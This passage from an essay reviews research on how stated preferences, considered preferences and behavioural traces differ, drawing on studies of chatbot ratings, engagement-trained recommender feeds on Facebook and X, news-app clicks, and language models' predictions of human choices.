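Another of Stafford's examples supports using choices as the standard less than it seems to. People say they want independent bookshops in town but buy their books online, and the shops close. No single customer can keep a shop open, so no customer was ever offered the choice between a town with a bookshop and a town without one. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* makes a similar point about platforms. Someone may want online debate to support democracy but may have nothing to click that expresses this.

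### Welfare and the desires people want to have

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1977 to using one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes him as saying that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Suppose Alice watches a 40-minute recital to the end because she promised her cousin she would. Her viewing log suggests strong interest, but she was bored throughout. Sen suggested that moral judgements require a ranking of rankings. Alice could have one ranking of videos by enjoyment and another by what she owes people, and think it better to follow the second tonight.

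The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the word "preference" differently, to mean an overall judgement that takes everything relevant into account, so in his sense Alice does prefer to watch the recital. But he also rejects defining welfare in terms of preferences, or preferences in terms of choices. In work with Michael McPherson, he treats preferences as evidence of welfare. They are reliable evidence if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. These two conditions are a useful test for behavioural traces. Alice's careful choice of an online course might meet them, while the clips she watches half asleep probably wouldn't.

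The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about the desires people have about their own desires. Franklin and colleagues cite him and give the example of people who have racist instincts and wish they didn't. A model could predict these people's snap reactions perfectly and still learn something they reject in themselves. Alice's wish to be drawn to science rather than games is a milder case.

Wishes about one's own desires aren't a perfect standard either. Alice may want to like science mainly because her friends like it, so social desirability is a problem here too. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish of this kind shouldn't automatically override a strong desire. If Alice loves game clips and only slightly wishes she didn't, it isn't obvious that an app should show her fewer of them.

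Another possible standard is people's considered preferences, the ones they would have under better conditions. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the view that a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer. The first counts people's *actual* preferences, the second their *informed* preferences (formed with accurate information and considered judgement), and the third the *ideal* preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought.

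Critics of the ideal version object that a fully informed Alice would be so unlike the real Alice that her wants might have no bearing on what is good for the real Alice. For example, the informed Alice would already know everything in a beginner's science clip. Some philosophers therefore ask what the informed Alice would want *for* the real Alice.

Fumagalli defends the informed version, in which the amount of information required can vary with the person and the choice. For Alice, it might mean showing her how she spent last month's viewing time and asking again the next morning, which an app could do. But different methods of working out informed preferences give different results, so whoever decides what to show her also influences what she concludes.

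### What people said and what they rewarded

So far I have described the views as if people had preferences waiting to be discovered. 

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. Franklin and colleagues note, for example, that people judge the same thing differently when they rate it alone than when they compare it with alternatives. If Alice has no settled view on science clips, a survey and a feed may each lead her to form one, and the two views can differ without either being false.

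In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they want from chatbots with the answers they rate highly. They reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much seven qualities mattered to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

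If people reward what they say they value, someone who puts safety first should give safer answers a bigger ratings bonus than other people do. Chen and colleagues found this with one way of measuring the qualities but not with another. When they used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, or of numbers and capitalised words for factuality, stated priorities made no difference on average (0.00 rating points). When they used other participants' perceptions of each model, the average bonus was 0.85 points, so people who cared more about safety gave relatively higher scores to models that others found safe. This link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality.

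Even 0.85 points is small, since scores within a conversation typically spanned 52 points. Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, mattered much more. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, other things being equal.

One explanation is poor self-knowledge. People may reward long answers without realising it and then explain their choices with whatever reasons sound plausible. But some participants clearly did know what they liked. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations. How they ranked the seven qualities didn't predict this. (The software that looked for such requests missed about four in five of them, so the result rests on the most explicit ones.)

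The problem could also be poor measurement. The count of numbers and capitalised words in an answer had almost no relation to how factual people found it, whereas they did find longer answers more factual. Someone who says that facts matter and then rewards a long answer may be doing what they said, even if they have misjudged the answer. Other participants' perceptions are a better measure in this respect, but part of their advantage may come from averaging many people's opinions. Perceptions of different qualities also overlap heavily, because models that seemed good in one way usually seemed good in the others.

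Or people's priorities may depend on context. People gave more weight to length when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and they penalised refusals less on controversial topics. If safety matters a great deal in one conversation and hardly at all in another, no single rating of its importance can be right for both.

The data can't fully separate these explanations, which have different consequences. If people don't know what they reward, their stated priorities are poor evidence of it. If the measures are bad, part of the gap comes from measurement error. If context is responsible, the statements and the scores may both be accurate, and we shouldn't expect one number to summarise them.

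Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a participant would score higher. A model with no personal information was right 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding personal information raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, and stated priorities brought no detectable improvement. Using a stronger general model, also without personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

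Participants differed consistently, especially over length, but six conversations each were too few to learn an individual's tastes. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations produced similarly low correlations even when they built in real differences between people. A short record of what someone rewards can therefore be a very poor guide to their tastes.

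PRISM is also only indirect evidence about behavioural traces. Its participants scored answers deliberately, so the study compares what people say they value in general with how they judge particular answers. Clicks made in passing might differ more from what people say they value, or differ in other ways.

### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that neither stated nor revealed preferences are the right target. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason. For example, Alice might like short science clips because she can repeat the facts at dinner. A system that has only her ranking of science clips above game clips might offer her an hour-long physics lecture.

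On their account, people construct preferences from values such as honesty, humour and health. They judge the options by each value, weigh the results where they can, and then decide. A person choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may be unable to weigh the results, and so find neither option better without finding them equally good. A model that gives every option a single score can't represent this.

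Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on their argument to reinterpret the ratings used in chatbot training. On this reading, a rater who compares two answers judges which better meets the criteria for that kind of answer, and the eventual user may want something different.

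The proposal still requires asking people what a good assistant does, and their answers can also be flattering or made up on the spot, though it may help that the question is about a job rather than about themselves. The proposal also seems to fit some systems better than others. A good tutor sometimes has to disappoint a student, but a good entertainment feed presumably gives people more or less what they want, so someone still has to decide which preferences to use.

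### One shift judged by each standard

Many people complain about outrage online and still engage with it. Suppose Alice asks a chatbot every evening for five posts about a plan to close her town's library. After the developer trains the model on clicks, the usual number of angry posts rises from one to four. Alice opens the angry posts most often, but tells a researcher she would like calmer ones.

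| Standard | Is the shift harmful? | Why the verdict might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | No, she opens more of the suggestions | Headlines may have misled her |
| What she says | Yes, she asked for calmer posts | She may have wanted to sound reasonable |
| Which desires she wants to have | Yes, if she wishes anger didn't attract her; no, if she thinks the closure deserves it | The wish may be weak, or borrowed from her friends |
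| What she would want if informed | It depends on what she says after comparing a month of angry posts with the calmer ones she missed | Whoever selects the posts influences her answer |
| What a good guide to local news would do | Yes, if the angry posts crowd out facts she needs | People may disagree about what the guide is for |

If Alice forms her view only when someone asks, the model hasn't departed from any preference she already had. A researcher could ask her in several ways and see whether she keeps objecting to the angry posts. If her answer changes with the wording, the researcher can't use it to decide whether the shift harmed her. But if the new suggestions omit the date of the council's vote on the library, they are flawed as a guide to local news, whatever she says about the tone.

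## What do recommender systems trained on engagement learn about their users?

Recommender systems learn about their users mostly from quick reactions. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether quick reactions teach a model different preferences from slower ones. The researchers rushed some people as they chose films, gave others plenty of time, and trained one model on each group's choices. They looked for a preference for suggestions from people of one's own race or gender, which many people would reject in themselves.

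### Films chosen in a hurry

In the first experiment, 981 people in the United States browsed 42 films, three at a time, and picked four. They knew they would get a link to watch one of the four, so the choice had a small consequence. Every film came with a real review and an invented reviewer, whose name, such as Meredith H. or Darnell P., suggested a race and a gender. Agan and colleagues assigned the names at random, so if people picked more films with reviewers like themselves, the quality of the films couldn't explain it.

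People were also randomly assigned to a rushed or an unrushed group. The rushed group had five minutes, a clock that counted down in milliseconds, and instructions warning that this wasn't much time. The unrushed group had 15 minutes, a calmer clock, and instructions saying that this was plenty.

The researchers then trained two models to predict which films a person would pick, one on the rushed choices and one on the unhurried ones. Both models used ten pieces of information about the film, the reviewer and the person choosing, including the reviewer's race and gender. Commercial systems may leave race out, but other data about a person can often stand in for it. Both models then ranked films for the same set of people, whose choices neither had seen. A second experiment repeated this with 753 white men, which made it easier to define who counted as own-group.

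| Advantage of own-group reviewers | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people's choices | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| Experiment 1, model's ranking | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2, people's choices | 0.8 points (not significant) | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| Experiment 2, model's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

Experiment 1 came out as Agan and colleagues had predicted. The two models differed only in the choices they had learned from, so the extra 1.7 places, relative to the model trained on unhurried choices, are a value shift in what the other model promotes.

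The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. People picked out-group films about 18 per cent of the time, so an advantage of 3.1 percentage points is noticeable. But the figure of 1.4 points for unhurried people is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the paper's regression results imply 0.9 points instead.

It also isn't clear whether time pressure made people less thoughtful or just less informed. One rushed participant complained of having no time to read any of the recommendations, and someone who can't read them has little besides the picture and the name to judge by. Agan and colleagues reply that if the name were a useful clue to the film, unhurried people would have used it too. This reply isn't conclusive, because unhurried people could read the recommendations and so had less need of clues. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since people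 scrolling through a feed are usually short of both time and information.

Experiment 2 is harder to explain. The rushed men showed slightly *less* own-group bias on average than the unhurried men, yet the model trained on the rushed men's choices was more biased. Chance is a plausible explanation. The researchers trained one model per group, and their significance tests appear to measure how consistently those two models ranked films, not how much the rankings would change if the researchers recruited other people and trained again.

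Larger versions of the experiment could help. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a public registration, describes plans for two experiments with 1,600 white men each. The rushed group gets five minutes in one and one minute in the other, because the researchers don't know how much time pressure makes people choose automatically. Each experiment is large enough to detect an effect about the size of the one they found in experiment 1. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

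### Why the models were more biased than the people

In experiment 2, neither group's choices showed a clear bias, but both models' rankings did. Much of the explanation is that a model averages.

People choose films for many reasons that aren't in the model's data, such as a half-remembered trailer or an actor they can't stand. These reasons make their choices vary so much that a slight preference for own-group reviewers is hard to see. The model can't reproduce this variation, because it gives two films the same score whenever its data about them match. The slight preference therefore accounts for a much larger share of the variation in the model's scores than in people's choices.

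Agan and colleagues illustrate this with invented click rates. On average, own-group items have a click rate one percentage point higher than out-group items. Click rates also vary from item to item, with a standard deviation of one point from factors the model can observe and five points from factors it can't. If one item is drawn at random from each group, the own-group item has the higher actual click rate about 56% of the time. The model's predictions keep the one-point average gap but leave out the five-point variation, so the own-group item has the higher predicted click rate about 76% of the time.

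Ranking films by predicted clicks can exaggerate the gap further, because a ranking keeps only the order of the predictions. If a model predicts a 20 per cent chance of a click for every own-group film and 19 per cent for every other film, all the own-group films go to the top.

Averaging also makes a bias easier to detect. In simulated samples of 50 items, tests on the raw clicks gave an average p-value of 0.42, and tests on the predictions gave 0.09. (The lower the p-value, the harder it is to attribute a difference to chance.) But the lower p-value can mislead, because in the simulation the average gap in the model's predictions equals the gap in its training data, including any part that arose by chance. Even if people had no bias, own-group items in a small sample would get a few more or a few fewer clicks than the others, and the model would apply that chance difference to everything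 it ranked. Its ranking would then be biased, which would matter to anyone it pushed down the list, but this would not be evidence that the users were biased. Something like this may have happened in experiment 2.

A model's bias, whatever its source, can affect what people do next. In a third experiment, 757 white men chose films in a hurry, some from a list in random order and others from a list ordered by a model trained on rushed choices from experiment 2. The model moved own-group films up by 8.3 places relative to the rest, about as much as it moved films in the person's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in people's choices was 0.9 points with the random list and 3.6 with the model's list, presumably because people start at the top. The instructions also told the second group that the order reflected what they would like, which may have added to the effect. Training the next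 model on those choices would start a feedback loop.

### Facebook's feed and its friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on Facebook, where they couldn't control what the systems learned from. They compared News Feed, which ranks posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. They reasoned that people react to posts without much thought but choose friends more carefully. In a survey of 300 people, respondents said they put more thought into adding a friend.

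For the main audit, 662 American users shared their screens with a research assistant over a video call. They rated each post made by a person among the first 60 items in their feeds, on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the assistant noted the poster's apparent race. Among posts with the same rating, those by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. A rating about 0.7 standard deviations higher was associated with the same rise in position. Users' ratings showed almost no preference for posts by people of their own race.

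The researchers also had 436 of the users go through their friend suggestions. They detected no own-race advantage in these and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. They repeated the audit with 198 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed placed posts from the user's own religious group 1.11 places higher. The estimated advantage in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but the sample was too small to rule out one of up to 0.84, so the difference between the two systems is much less certain in India.

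Hasty reactions are only one possible explanation for the contrast. News Feed ranks posts from people the user has already accepted as friends, whereas the friend-suggestion system ranks people the user may barely know. Users also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them but suggested friends by how familiar they were, so the two comparisons held different things constant. Facebook may also promote posts from a user's closest friends. If close friends are more often of the same race, News Feed would show this pattern even if everyone reacted thoughtfully. The researchers found that the pattern persisted among posts from people outside the family, which weakens this explanation somewhat, but some friends are much closer than others.

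People might also have hidden a preference for their own race when they rated the posts. That would have been hard to do consistently over dozens of posts, and when the researchers asked 50 participants about the study's purpose, none mentioned race.

The audit's one direct measure of behaviour is the last ten posts that users had reacted to. Of these, 59.9 per cent came from people of the user's own race, compared with 50.5 per cent of the first ten posts in the feed and 44.7 per cent of the posts that users most wanted to see. This pattern would be expected if users favour their own race more in their reactions than in what they want to see, and the feed learns from their reactions. But the reactions come from only 102 people, who could react only to posts they had seen, so the feed may have caused part of the preference in their reactions.

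### What Twitter's ranking added

Any audit of a feed has to allow for people choosing whom to follow. If Alice follows angry accounts, an angry feed may be what she wants. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, therefore compared two feeds for each person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) and collected the first ten tweets that its engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then read all these tweets in a shuffled order and answered, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

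Users said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Showing the newest tweets first involves no judgement about what anyone likes, so a system built to predict people's interests should have done much better if engagement were a good guide to what people say they want. For political tweets, users wanted the ranked ones less than the newest, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

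The ranked tweets were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets), more partisan, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents. They also felt more of every emotion that Milli and colleagues asked about, including happiness.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had said they most wanted, out of the 20 or so collected. This feed was bound to rate well with users, because their ratings decided what went into it. It also contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. However, most of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and most of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement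 feed.

In their ratings, Facebook users favoured their own race less than the feed did, whereas Twitter users favoured their own political side more than the feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly deliberate. I think many people would be ashamed to prefer posts from their own race but not to prefer posts from their own party.

A feed based on users' stated wishes would keep the second preference. However, the pool of tweets may exaggerate the effect, because it held only about 20 per person, half of them picked for engagement, and may have included few civil tweets from the other side for users to want.

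### Values on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values in general, whereas Milli and colleagues asked about particular tweets. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X reported their values on Schwartz's scale and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A fine-tuned language model labelled the posts for the scale's 19 values. The researchers then estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from an account the user followed would reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

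They correlated each person's ranking of the values with several other rankings. A negative correlation means that values placed high in one ranking tend to be placed low in the other.

| Compared with a person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values in posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
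| Values in posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values that the feed promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Users followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's ranking of those accounts' posts correlated negatively with the users' values (−0.15 on average). A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the evidence is stronger for Democrats than for users in general.

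The promoted values were mostly those in Schwartz's conservation group, such as conformity to rules, societal security and tradition. The feed demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability or concern for all people. Epstein and colleagues seem to have estimated one such pattern for the whole feed rather than one per user. If so, the −0.15 means that the feed's general tilt goes against most people's priorities, not that X worked out what each person cared about and promoted the opposite. The labels are also rough, as human labels are, and a furious post about crime can express concern for security.

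Epstein and colleagues suspect that this happens because people reply to posts they object to, and the system learns from those replies to show them more such posts. This is plausible, but the evidence on replies is slight. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies that 149 people made over 24 hours, 6.8 per cent were replies, or about 65. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein adds that the party difference might simply reflect a larger supply of right-wing posts.

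*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article about the paper from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, goes too far in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up most of the engagement in the paper's data, and users were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with.

If replies do turn out to be the problem, haste can't fully explain it. Writing a reply takes more effort than liking a post, and Agan and colleagues count commenting as less automatic than letting a video play. Someone who replies "this is a disgraceful thing to say about nurses" has stated a view quite clearly, but a system that only counts replies ignores what they wrote. The error then comes from treating an objection as interest, and slowing people down wouldn't correct it.

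### Same topics, different posts

Other evidence suggests that clicks and stated interests agree rather well. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed six months of logs from a mobile news app whose users choose the categories that interest them. For 77 per cent of the 698 users with usable data, the category they clicked most was among those they had chosen.

Much of that agreement would arise by chance. When Park gave each user somebody else's list of interests, the figure fell only from 77 to 62 per cent. One likely reason is that a single category drew 69 per cent of all clicks, so almost anyone's list had a good chance of containing a given user's favourite. Users' own stated interests therefore carry some information about them, but only enough to raise agreement by 15 percentage points.

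Users' chosen interests are worse at capturing the rest of what they read. Park compared each user's chosen categories with the three they clicked most, and divided the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when a user's clicks were paired with someone else's chosen categories. Some of this mismatch arises because many users clicked only a few times. Among those with at least five clicks, the average was 0.30. Some users may also have edited their chosen categories to match what they were already reading, since the app allowed changes and kept only the latest version.

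Few of the clicks can be attributed to the app's recommender. Where the app had logged a personal list of recommendations for the day, only 11 per cent of clicks were on articles from that list. About two-thirds of all clicks came through the headline sections. A model trained on this log would therefore learn both what users like and which articles the app had put in its headline sections.

Park's results are consistent with the audits of Twitter and X, because news categories are broad. Alice could choose "politics" as an interest, click on politics more than anything else, and still wish the articles were less angry. Her clicks and her stated interests would match by category.

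### What the model learns and what the company does with it

An audit of a feed measures the combined effect of a model's predictions and a company's decisions about how to use them. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender as predicting clicks when the aim is to identify preferences.

Large platforms usually predict several reactions and combine the predictions in a weighted sum. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. The weights are a business decision. According to Epstein and colleagues, X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

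A model may correctly predict that a user, Alice, has a 10 per cent chance of liking a calm post about the library and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. It may also correctly predict that she has a 4 per cent chance of liking an angry post and a 2 per cent chance of replying to it.

| Weight on a reply (a like counts 1) | Calm post | Angry post | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.06 | Calm |
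| 27 | 0.235 | 0.58 | Angry |

The model has learned the same things about Alice in both rows. Her feed differs only because the company changed its formula. An auditor who saw the angry post at the top couldn't tell whether the model had misjudged her or the company had decided that promoting arguments was good for business.

X seems to have made roughly this kind of change. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, confirmed on X that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said it no longer did. According to 404 Media, Bier wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. The company therefore gave predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, which Bier says cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If Bier's account is right, though, changing the weights removed most of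 the ragebait, which might have been mistaken for evidence of what users want.

The film experiments are useful here because they had no such formula. Each model predicted only whether a person would pick a film, and ranked films by those predictions. Any difference between the two models' rankings came from the training choices, through either bias or chance.

A company can also change what the model predicts. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues first had 898 people go through 52 posts of news articles. For each article, people indicated whether they felt inclined to read it now or save it for later, and rated how much they *actually* wanted to read it and how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers trained one set of models to predict the "actual" ratings and another to predict the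 "ideal" ones, both from a person's inclinations to read or save other articles.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people each got one recommendation, based on their predicted actual preferences, on their predicted ideal preferences, or on nothing at all. Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than a random article on every measure. The comparison between them covers the 2,504 people for whom the two would have differed:

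| Measure | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Readers gave lower ratings for enjoyment and liking, but higher ratings on most other measures, when the system recommended what they ideally wanted. The "ideal" system was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the "actual" system was more likely to suggest a celebrity paternity scandal. Unsurprisingly, people enjoyed the scandal more and felt better off for reading about their finances. Some may also have felt that a finance article *ought* to leave them better off, and rated it accordingly.

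Both sets of models learned from answers to a question, so the experiment didn't compare clicks with stated preferences. Everyone also had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. On a real site, the 60 per cent who turned down the "ideal" article would have read something else or left. Each person read only one article, so we don't know whether people would still feel better off after a month of reading about personal finance.

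## What does a model trained on text get wrong about what people do?

A click log includes every click, but people write about only a small part of their lives, and rarely the dull part. Few mention that they breathed out or scrolled past an advertisement, while newspapers may cover one murder for weeks. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who were interested in programs that gather facts from text, called this *reporting bias* in 2013. They warned that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens.

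Language models learn from the same slanted record. Alice told a friend about her six game clips because they had annoyed her, but on most evenings she wouldn't mention them. People also tend to leave out what makes them look foolish, and editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from much of what reaches print. Some of the record is unflattering, such as crime reports and confessions. Still, a model trained only on text would probably learn more about what people argue over and admire than about what they do without comment.

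### Gamblers who do the sums

Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $7. The gamble is worth $3.50 on average (its *expected value*), so a person who always maximised expected value would take the $5. Real people follow that rule only loosely, with a correlation of 0.48 between the rule and their choices over 9,831 problems of this kind. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, it predicted that they would follow the rule much more closely than they did. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. Without written reasoning, its predictions followed the rule much less closely (0.28), but they also matched people's choices less well (0.48).

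The models made a similar assumption when they inferred what people want from what they choose. Someone who picks one sweet over a bag of two others probably likes it a lot. GPT-4o ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a preference, and its ranking almost exactly matched that of a theory of rational choice (a correlation of 0.95). People rank the choices in much the same way, so they too seem to assume that others choose more sensibly than they really do. A model could have picked up this assumption from text in which people explain one another's behaviour, though the experiments don't show where it came from. An assistant that made the same assumption about Alice would take her evening of game clips as good evidence that she wants more of them.

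Those models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the prediction task on the models of 2026. Most of the newer research looks at what models choose for themselves. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before they answer maximised expected gains unless instructed otherwise, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also places the leading reasoning models close to a rational decision-maker. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while the most advanced ones often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

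A model can also make the same choices as people without weighing the options in the same way. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a premium one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, others as a routine replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product after the first kind of prompt, and people shift in the same direction. The paper tested the theory that people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where this could be measured, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. A model that doesn't show both might predict shoppers' choices well at familiar prices but badly after a price rise.

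### Which headline got the clicks?

Between 2013 and 2015, the news site Upworthy ran thousands of tests in which it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, kept the comparisons in which only the headline varied. They asked a small language model, Qwen3-8B, in its version before any assistant training, which of two headlines it would click. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the results of earlier tests and had it predict the results of later ones.

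| Method | Pairs right, out of 2,892 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on the clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on the clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the clicks | 86.5% |

Guessing would get half the pairs right, and the 8B model did barely better than that until it was trained on clicks. A fine-tuned model 13 times smaller beat Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available to the researchers. Better prompting made little difference. Opus got 73.7 per cent of a 600-pair subset right with long reasoning and five votes per pair, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 71.2 per cent of the full set right when its prompt included ten similar solved pairs.

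In one pair, the winning headline was "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." The loser was "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" The loser drew less than a quarter as many clicks per showing, but both Opus and the 8B model picked it before fine-tuning. Jung and An chose this example because only the loser has a question mark. Upworthy's readers tended to avoid headlines with question marks (a correlation of −0.17 between having one and winning), whereas the 8B model tended to pick them (+0.08). It still did so when asked which headline *had got* more clicks, so the wording of the request doesn't explain the tendency. Like readers, Opus tended to avoid question marks, but less than half as strongly (−0.07).

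Jung and An interpret the answers they got from asking models as stated preferences. That goes further than their data, because they didn't ask any readers what they liked. People may well say they enjoy headlines that contain a question, but the preference could also be a quirk of the model.

When Jung and An left the 8B model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal activity, the classifier got 81.3 per cent of pairs right. The model had apparently already learned from text to represent the relevant differences between headlines, and the classifier learned from the clicks which differences attract readers. But those readers were Upworthy's, and most came from social media more than a decade ago, so a good part of the gain may come from learning the habits of one audience rather than of people in general.

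The pairs were also easier to judge than the choices editors typically face, because Jung and An included only headlines whose click rates clearly differed. When the fine-tuned model had to pick the best headline from a whole set, usually of about four, it was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

### Where training on behaviour gained little

Jung and An repeated the comparison on other kinds of behaviour, this time handling each kind separately, both when asking Sonnet and when fine-tuning the 8B model. The samples differ between some rows, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

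| What the models predicted | Asked | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per view of short videos, from the title and frame text | 61.7% | 79.1% |
| Which news article a reader clicked, from the titles | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| The same, with the reader's history | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| How long people watched a video, from its text | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| The same, with the viewer's history | 59.4% | 56.1% |

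For news, giving the model the reader's history helped far more than fine-tuning did. If the prompt shows that someone has opened nine football stories this week, the model can suggest a tenth without being trained on a million clicks. The history is still a record of behaviour, which the developer has put in the prompt instead of the training data, so this result doesn't show that text is more useful than behavioural data.

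Nothing predicted watch time well. A video's text presumably contains little information about whether a viewer will keep watching, which may depend more on the pictures, the sound or how tired the viewer is.

The gain on likes held up on 200 new videos when the model had frame text (78 per cent against 58), but the model may have learned something about how likes vary with video length, which reveals little about what people enjoy. In the original sample, a rule based only on length got 68.6 per cent right, and the fine-tuned model got 71.8 per cent from the title alone. Its lead over Sonnet also did not hold up when Jung and An compared videos of similar length.

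### Users who like everything

Responding to a headline and liking something are single reactions, but an evening online involves many. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of activity from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Their dataset, OmniBehavior, has 2.12 million logged actions, including watching, liking, searching, buying and arguing with customer service. The researchers gave 11 language models a user's profile, history and current situation, and had them predict what the user did next.

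The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100. Three human annotators averaged 56.1 on a sample of the same tasks, so the tasks were hard for people too. The models learned something from the histories. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, one model scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with somebody else's.

The simulated users were much more active than real users, who mostly just watched and gave a positive response, such as a like or a purchase, less than 10 per cent of the time. Two of the models overestimated engagement by 40 to 60 per cent.

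The simulated users were also too alike. Chen and colleagues compared how much each person's behaviour varied over time with how much people differed from one another. The ratio of the first to the second was about 0.29 for real users, so individuals were easy to tell apart. For simulated users it was 0.7 to 0.87, so two simulated people differed hardly more than one did from week to week.

In conversations with customer service, the simulated users stayed neutral or cheerful where real ones were often furious. The true gap in temper may be larger, because the researchers had already removed hate speech and other harmful material from the logs. (A language model judged the sentiment, though, and might misread some of the complaints.)

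Reporting bias could explain the excess activity. People comment on videos that moved them and write nothing about the hundreds of others they watch, so a model could learn to predict that watching usually leads to a reaction. Text is a less likely cause of the politeness, since angry customers post many complaints online.

### Text or later training?

Chen and colleagues attribute the politeness to alignment, the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. They couldn't test this because all 11 of their models had this training. A fairer test would compare an assistant with its *base model*, the version trained only to predict text.

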